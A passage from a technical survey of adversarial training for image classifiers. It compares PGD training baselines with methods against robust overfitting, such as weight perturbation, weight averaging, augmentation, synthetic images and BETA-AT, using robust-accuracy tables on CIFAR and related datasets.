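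If so, the fast methods have an advantage over the plain row that doesn't come from their training attacks. Averaging may not explain all of the 6.2-point gap on CIFAR-10, since Gowal and colleagues gained only 1.4 points when they added it to early-stopped PGD training on a larger network. The plain row's robust accuracy also looks low compared with that of other early-stopped networks. Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% with a ResNet-18, without averaging or label smoothing. The plain row's clean accuracy of 85.35% is 2.8 points above theirs, and high clean accuracy with low robust accuracy is typical of a network trained past its peak robust accuracy. The validation rule should have prevented that, so the learning-rate schedule or another unlisted difference may be responsible.

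The averaged row is the fairer baseline, and the fast methods come close to it in much less training time. NuAT comes within 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 in 42% of the time, and LIET comes within half a point on all three datasets in about 40% of the time or less. But Pan and Yao's conclusion that single-step methods can surpass PGD training holds clearly only against the plain row.

PGD training with averaging is also more dependable across datasets than the single-step methods NuAT and GAT, although all three score nearly the same on CIFAR-10. NuAT, the strongest fast method on CIFAR-10 in the original benchmark, drops to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, about half the score of averaged PGD training, and its three runs there differ widely. GAT scores 49.15% on CIFAR-10 but only 11.33% on Tiny-ImageNet.

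Pan's later method is the strongest competitor to PGD training in the benchmark. It combines penalties like those of NuAT and FGSM-PGI with a safeguard against catastrophic overfitting. It takes about half as long to train as averaged PGD training, ties with it on CIFAR-10, and leads by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 on Tiny-ImageNet. Results vary little enough between seeds that the Tiny-ImageNet lead is unlikely to be due to chance in training.

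The two methods did not get the same tuning, though. Pan chose the penalty strengths separately for each dataset after small searches, but took the PGD training results unchanged from the benchmark. The CIFAR-100 lead depends on that search. With one penalty at strength 1.0, the method scored 26.6%, below averaged PGD training, and it reached 27.15% only at about 1.25. Gowal and colleagues gained a point on CIFAR-10 by adjusting the radius of PGD training, so a comparable search for the baseline could plausibly close a gap of 0.25 points.

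The benchmark includes neither TRADES nor MART, so it does not help settle the original dispute. It tests whether training that takes less compute can be as robust as PGD training, whereas Rice and colleagues made a claim about methods that were supposed to be more robust.

### What the leaders on RobustBench add

The stated aim of the RobustBench leaderboard is to track real progress in robustness. Its best entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 exceed 72% robust accuracy, almost 19 points above the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues. Choosing a different checkpoint would not close a gap that large, but most of the gap does not come from better training losses.

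Experiments by Gowal and colleagues help show how much different changes contribute to such a gap. Their PGD-trained WRN-34-20 scored 52.91%. Switching to TRADES, averaging the weights, replacing ReLU with SiLU and using a larger batch raised the same architecture's score to 56.82%. A much larger network, the WRN-70-16, added only 0.3 points. Adding unlabelled images and changing the learning-rate schedule then raised AutoAttack accuracy from 57.20% to 65.88%. The gain with extra data was more than twice the gain from the training changes on the WRN-34-20, and about eight times the gain from TRADES alone.

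Pan and Yao report that leading entries now use much larger synthetic datasets, with hundreds of millions of images, and architectures ranging from ResNets to vision transformers. They warn that with so many synthetic images, some may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores. To show that an entry's training method is better than PGD training, researchers would need to run PGD training on the same network and data and evaluate the best checkpoint from that run.

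### The baseline a new method has to beat

The broad form of the 2020 claim does not hold, because the one method Rice and colleagues tested it on beats PGD training once the weight decay is equal. A narrower form does hold: most of TRADES's 2019 lead over PGD training came from the weak baseline, and a well-tuned, early-stopped PGD network trained only on CIFAR-10 stays within about 2 points of TRADES on the same architecture. The best of the newer fast methods reach the same level with less compute, but only Pan's method leads averaged PGD training by more than the noise between seeds.

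The table gives reference values for PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without extra data, which readers can compare with the results in a new paper. The accuracies are measured with AutoAttack, except those from Gowal and colleagues, whose own attack suite gives almost identical results.

| Network | Additions to early stopping | Robust accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 48.51 | Pang and colleagues |
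| ResNet-18 | Weight averaging, label smoothing | 50.49 | Pan and Yao |
| WRN-28-10 | None | 50.80 | Gowal and colleagues |
| WRN-28-10 | Weight averaging | 52.21 | Gowal and colleagues |
| WRN-34-10 | None | 52.19 | Pang and colleagues |
| WRN-34-10 | Label smoothing, smooth activation function | 53.01 | Pang and colleagues |
| WRN-34-20 | None | 53.26 | Pang and colleagues |
| WRN-34-20 | Label smoothing, smooth activation function | 53.66 | Pang and colleagues |

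A small network with averaging and label smoothing comes within 0.3 points of a WRN-28-10 without them, which has about three times as many parameters. Both additions add little computation and work with many training losses, so a new method that uses them should be compared with a baseline that does too. If a paper reports about 44% under AutoAttack for a PGD-trained ResNet-18, its baseline is 4 to 6 points too weak, and any smaller gain could come from the weak baseline alone.

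## Methods that reduce robust overfitting, judged at the best and the final checkpoint

Methods designed to prevent robust overfitting should also be compared with an early-stopped baseline. A method that raises robust accuracy only at the final checkpoint serves the same purpose as early stopping, but one that also raises it at the best checkpoint makes the network more robust than early stopping can. This comparison is fair only if researchers choose the best checkpoint in the same way for the method and the baseline.

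### Weight penalties, cutout and mixup

Rice and colleagues tested several standard remedies for overfitting in PGD training of a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An l1 penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, and an l2 penalty is also called weight decay. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image. Mixup trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion.

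The table shows accuracy under PGD-10 for each remedy at its best strength. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on the test images. In the first row, the final figures are for the checkpoint selected by early stopping on validation images.

| Method | Robust, best (%) | Robust, final (%) | Clean, best (%) | Clean, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3 | 53.1 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
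| l1 penalty | 51.4 | 47.0 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| l2 penalty | 53.6 | 44.8 or 48.6 | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 | 83.6 | 83.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 | 81.0 | 76.7 |

None of the four methods clearly adds robustness. The largest gain at the best checkpoint is 0.4 points, or 40 test images, which mixup reached only after its strength was tuned.

Cutout and mixup prevent much of the decline. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), a similar network trained without either method ended at 44.44% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 6 to 7 points lower than with cutout or mixup. But both methods still end about 2 points below the checkpoint that early stopping selected, and mixup also reduces clean accuracy.

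The final figure for the l2 penalty is uncertain because two tables in the paper give different values. The main table gives a robust error of 55.2% (44.8% accuracy), while the appendix gives 51.4% (48.6% accuracy). The 44.8% accuracy is more likely to be right, because the appendix and the main text both report a fall of 8.8 points, which matches only that figure. If so, the l2 penalty did almost nothing to prevent the decline.

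Stronger penalties remove the decline in robust test accuracy, but they also stop the network from learning well. With the largest l1 and l2 penalties, robust accuracy stayed low throughout the run and was nearly the same on the training and test images. A small gap between the best and final checkpoints is no advantage if it comes from lower robust accuracy at the best checkpoint.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

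Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the network's weights as well as its images. It looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even after the worst small shift v:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{v}\; L(\theta+v), \qquad \lVert v_l\rVert \le \gamma\,\lVert \theta_l\rVert \ \text{ for every layer } l$$

Here L is the average loss on attacked images, and γ limits the shift to a fraction of each layer's size, usually 0.5% or 1%. The limit is relative because multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by ten and dividing the next by ten leaves its output unchanged, so an absolute limit would have no fixed meaning. Each training step has three parts:

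1. PGD-10 perturbs the images, as in ordinary PGD training.
2. One gradient step shifts the weights in the direction that most raises the loss on those images.
3. The optimizer calculates its update at the shifted weights, applies it, and removes the shift.

This favours flat minima, where small changes to the weights do little harm, and adds about 8% to training time. Random shifts to the weights are much less efficient. They had to be as large as the weights themselves to flatten the loss to a similar degree, and at that size they made the network hard to train.

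The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD for a pre-activation ResNet-18, averaged over five runs. Each best checkpoint is the one that was most robust on the test images. For CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, the two best-checkpoint figures come from a separate experiment in the paper, with γ at 0.5% instead of 1%.

| Data and norm | PGD training, best → final (%) | With weight perturbation, best → final (%) | Gain at best (points) | Gain at final (points) |
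|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 52.79 → 44.44 | 55.39 → 54.73 | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 69.15 → 65.93 | 72.69 → 72.08 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 27.22 → 20.82 | 30.71 → 30.28 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l2 | 41.33 → 35.27 | 45.60 → 44.66 | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| SVHN, l-infinity | 53.36 → 44.49 | 59.12 → 55.87 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| SVHN, l2 | 66.87 → 65.03 | 72.57 → 67.73 | 5.7 | 2.7 |

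Weight perturbation raises robust accuracy at the best checkpoint in all six cases, so it does more than early stopping. But on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, early stopping alone would provide about four fifths of weight perturbation's gain at the final checkpoint.

The size of the decline between the best and final checkpoints is a poor measure of a method. In the l2 run on SVHN, weight perturbation increased the decline from 1.8 to 4.8 points, yet the network was more robust at both checkpoints.

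The gain is smaller under AutoAttack. For a WRN-34-10 with PGD training, robust accuracy at the best checkpoint rose from 52.60% to 54.04%. The paper also reports a gain of 3.1 points for TRADES, but its baseline of 53.08% is the same as Croce and Hein's result for the originally published network. That network was trained with weaker weight decay, which could account for much of the gain.

### Weight averaging

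Weight averaging keeps a second set of weights, θ′, which follows the trained weights θ slowly. After every training step,

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Training continues from the current weights θ, but researchers evaluate the averaged weights θ′. The weights from k steps ago make up a fraction (1 − τ)τᵏ of the average. With τ = 0.999, half of the average comes from the most recent 693 steps, or about seven epochs of CIFAR-10 at batch size 512.

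Averaging a model's weights over the course of training cancels some of the noise in individual updates. It also acts like an ensemble, because networks from different points in training make somewhat different mistakes. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, weight averaging raised the robust accuracy of early-stopped PGD training by 1.4 points.

Weight averaging does not prevent robust overfitting. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that the averaged network also loses robustness after the learning rate cut, but more slowly. As training continues, later, less robust weights replace those from around the peak in the average.

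Wang and colleagues used averaging with τ = 0.995 in all their runs, so half of the average comes from the last 138 steps, or about one and a half epochs. Without synthetic images, robust accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

### Learned smoothing

*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined weight averaging with self-distillation, in which a network learns from the predictions of an already trained network of the same kind. It used stochastic weight averaging, which takes an equal average of the sets of weights collected late in training instead of gradually discounting older ones.

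AI-Scholar's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes a training loss with three parts. The first is the usual loss on attacked images. The other two penalize differences between the network's predictions and those of two teachers, one trained adversarially and one on clean images. The teachers' predictions spread some probability over several classes, which discourages the network from becoming extremely confident about an ambiguous image.

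Chen and colleagues report that the combination raises robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points across several datasets and training methods. The robust gains are probably measured against early-stopped baselines, since preventing the decline would usually add more than 2 points at the final checkpoint. The main benefit is therefore better clean accuracy at about the same robustness. The method requires training two teachers and still requires choosing a good checkpoint for the robust teacher.

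*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) combines a self-distillation method with weight averaging and weight perturbation, and reports that the combination beat the previous best results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. This suggests that the three techniques don't simply duplicate one another.

### Data augmentation

Rice and colleagues concluded that augmentation adds nothing to early stopping, but Rebuffi and colleagues found that it does help once the weights are averaged. They trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs and compared the usual padding and random cropping with several other augmentations, including CutMix, which replaces part of an image with a patch from another.

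Without averaging, CutMix and cutout peaked at about the same robust accuracy as ordinary cropping, and mixup peaked lower. Robust accuracy then declined with cutout but not with CutMix or mixup. By the reading rule, none of the three was better than early stopping.

With averaging, CutMix beat cropping by 3.06 points under a strong suite of attacks, and mixup beat cropping by 0.91. An average works best when the networks in it are all robust and make different mistakes. CutMix keeps robust accuracy from falling late in training, so the average includes many robust networks.

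Mixup is the more surprising case, because it had the lower peak without averaging but produced the more robust network with it. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports the same reversal. A method that does not improve the best checkpoint by itself may therefore still help when combined with another. Testing this requires comparing the best checkpoint of the full combination with that of the same combination without the new method.

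Li and Spratling (2023) argue in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* that a well-designed augmentation can help even without averaging. They distinguish an augmentation's hardness from its diversity. More diversity can improve both clean and robust accuracy, while more hardness can improve robustness but reduce clean accuracy. Their scheme, IDBH, had the best robust accuracy of the augmentations that Wang and colleagues list for training without extra data.

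*Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) tested five augmentation methods and found that new ones improved robustness only when combined with classical ones such as flipping and rotation, and reduced it when used alone.

### Generated images

Synthetic images give the largest gains at both checkpoints. Wang and colleagues generated images of each CIFAR-10 class with a diffusion model whose developers had released its weights. For the run with one million images, they generated five million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. Each epoch still used 50,000 images, 15,000 original and 35,000 synthetic, so the extra data did not lengthen training.

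With a larger pool, the network trains on each image less often. The table shows the average number of times it had trained on an image by the best epoch and by the end of the 400-epoch run, calculated from the number of images and the best epoch in each run.

| Synthetic images | Best epoch | Average uses by best epoch | Average uses by epoch 400 | Fall under AutoAttack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
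| None | 91 | 91 | 400 | 9.1 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 86 | 200 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 91 | 133 | 5.4 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 73 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 36 | 36 | none |
| 1 million | 394 | 19 | 19 | none |

In the three runs with a clear decline, robust accuracy peaked after the network had trained on each image about 90 times on average. Two further runs without synthetic images, at a larger batch size, peaked similarly at epochs 86 and 88, although one lasted 400 epochs and the other 800, so the learning rate followed a different course in each. This suggests that the decline depends on how often the network revisits its training images, which is consistent with the memorization explanations.

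The pattern comes from only five runs on one dataset, and the averages combine original and synthetic images, which appear at different rates. If it holds more generally, synthetic images only postpone robust overfitting. A run with one million synthetic images would reach 90 uses per image at about epoch 1,900, and one with 20 million at about epoch 36,000. None of the published runs came close to those lengths, so in practice the decline has disappeared.

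The generated images have to be realistic. With only five sampling steps, the diffusion model produced poor images, and training on one million of them gave 57.78% accuracy under AutoAttack. With 20 steps, accuracy was 63.35%.

Stronger augmentation no longer helped once the network was trained with one million synthetic images. Ordinary cropping and flipping gave 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, while five stronger augmentations, including CutMix and IDBH, gave between 62.81% and 63.30%. Synthetic images and augmentation both make the training data more varied, so a network with enough synthetic images may gain little from stronger augmentation.

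### BETA-AT

BETA-AT is the clearest example of a method that improves the final checkpoint but barely changes the best one. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, which introduced it, argues that PGD training uses the wrong objective for the attack, because maximizing cross-entropy does not necessarily cause a classification error.

Suppose an attack on a ten-class network can produce either of two outcomes. In the first, the correct class has a probability just above 10% and every other class has slightly less, so the prediction is still correct and the cross-entropy is about 2.3. In the second, the correct class has just under 50% and one wrong class has just over 50%, so the prediction is wrong but the cross-entropy is only about 0.7. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would choose the first outcome and miss the error.

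BETA, short for "best targeted attack", instead maximizes the lead of a wrong class over the correct one:

$$\max_{j\neq y}\;\max_{\delta\in S}\;\big[z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

where z gives the network's scores and y is the correct class. If the result is positive, the network misclassifies the image. The attack prepares a separate perturbation for every wrong class and keeps the most successful. BETA-AT then trains the network on that perturbation with ordinary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 there are nine wrong classes, so each attack step needs about nine times as many gradient calculations as PGD.

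The paper trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and chose the best checkpoints on validation images. It tested them with FGSM, PGD-10, 40-step PGD, BETA and Auto-PGD. Because every attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, the last column shows the lowest accuracy under any of the five. The number after BETA-AT is the number of attack steps used in training, and the other methods used ten.

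| Training method | PGD-10, best → final (%) | Auto-PGD, best → final (%) | Lowest of five attacks, best → final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.74 → 39.90 | 44.36 → 42.62 | 43.64 → 39.45 |
| TRADES | 47.85 → 42.31 | 43.34 → 41.33 | 43.34 → 40.97 |
| MART | 49.08 → 41.12 | 45.00 → 42.90 | 44.81 → 41.12 |
| BETA-AT, 10 | 45.67 → 45.39 | 44.32 → 44.12 | 44.32 → 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 | 49.96 → 48.67 | 45.27 → 45.25 | 45.27 → 45.25 |

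With ten steps, BETA-AT trails PGD training at the best checkpoint by 1.1 points under PGD-10 and matches it under Auto-PGD. At the final checkpoint, it leads by 5.5 points under PGD-10 but only 1.5 under Auto-PGD. Oddly, the final PGD-trained network is more accurate under Auto-PGD, supposedly the stronger attack, than under PGD-10. Judged by the lowest of the five figures, BETA-AT leads by 0.7 points at the best checkpoint and 4.7 at the final one.

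The 20-step version does better but needs about 18 times as many gradient calculations per attack as ten-step PGD training. It also doesn't beat a well-tuned baseline. Its 45.27% under Auto-PGD is below the 48.51% that Pang and colleagues measured under the stronger AutoAttack for an early-stopped ResNet-18 with plain PGD training.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* repeats the conclusion that BETA-AT eliminates robust overfitting and performs comparably to PGD training when both use early stopping. The original BETA-AT paper also suggests that robust overfitting results from giving the attacker the wrong loss. That is hard to reconcile with the other methods here, because weight perturbation nearly removes the decline in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 while the attacker still maximizes cross-entropy, and synthetic images remove it with the standard TRADES attack.

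### The gains side by side

The next table compares the main methods on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. A dash means the comparison has no matching figure. Gains in different rows are not directly comparable because the networks and attacks differ.

| Method | Network and test attack | Gain at best (points) | Gain at final (points) | How the researchers chose the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
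| Cutout, Rice and colleagues | Pre-activation ResNet-18, PGD-10 | 0.0 | – | Test images, PGD-10 |
| Weight perturbation | Pre-activation ResNet-18, 20-step PGD | 2.6 | 10.3 | Test images, 20-step PGD |
| Weight averaging, Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10, strong suite | 1.4 | – | Validation images, 40-step PGD |
| CutMix added to averaging, Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-28-10, strong suite | 3.1 | – | Validation images, 40-step PGD |
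| One million synthetic images, Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10, AutoAttack | 9.0 | 18.2 | Validation images, 40-step PGD |
| BETA-AT with ten steps | ResNet-18, lowest of five attacks | 0.7 | 4.7 | Validation images |

Learned smoothing is not in the table because its gains were published as a range across several datasets and attacks. In the three rows that list gains at both checkpoints, the gain at the final checkpoint is at least twice the gain at the best one.

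### Where the gap has closed

Two approaches lose almost no robust accuracy between the best and the final checkpoint on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks: ReBAT, and adversarial distillation from a teacher that is uncertain about the hardest images.

Methods that reduce the decline in robustness after the best checkpoint have not always made the best checkpoint more robust. Under AutoAttack, ReBAT's best checkpoint is only 0.2 points ahead of the averaged PGD training in Pan and Yao's benchmark, but the two results come from slightly different networks and settings. The Muon optimizer nearly removed the decline on a pre-activation ResNet-18, but its best checkpoint was 2 points less robust than SGD's.

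The gap remains large for vision transformers and on ImageNet, even with Muon. When a network trains against two types of attack, the gap can be small for one and large for the other.

### What a flat curve is worth

A method that only prevents the decline can still be useful. If the final checkpoint is as good as the best one, nobody needs to hold out images to choose between them, and checkpoint selection doesn't bias the reported accuracy. This saves little data on CIFAR-10, where 1,000 validation images are enough, but it could matter more on a small dataset.

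A flat robust-accuracy curve also makes the result less sensitive to the length of training. With plain PGD training, stopping a few dozen epochs too late can lower robust accuracy by several points. With a flat curve, a researcher can train longer without that risk and may gain clean accuracy. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* points out that early stopping trades clean accuracy for robustness, because clean accuracy usually improves with longer training. In the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, early stopping lowered clean accuracy by only half a point.

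Reducing robust overfitting helps most when no validation attack is both reliable and fast enough to run on every checkpoint. Early stopping with a weak attack can select a network that only appears robust. If robustness truly stays level, researchers can train to the end and use their computing budget for one thorough test of the final network.

Methods that reduce robust overfitting need to be tested under more than one attack, because a flat curve under one attack doesn't rule out poor robustness to another. For example, the loss scaling of Yu and colleagues gave a flat curve under PGD, but the final network did very badly under AutoAttack.

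Most of these methods also require choosing a strength setting. A weight perturbation that is too small does not prevent the decline, and one that is too large lowers robust accuracy on both training and test images. Finding a good value on a new dataset requires validation images and a reliable attack, as early stopping does, so the method avoids these requirements only if a setting from earlier work also suits the new dataset.
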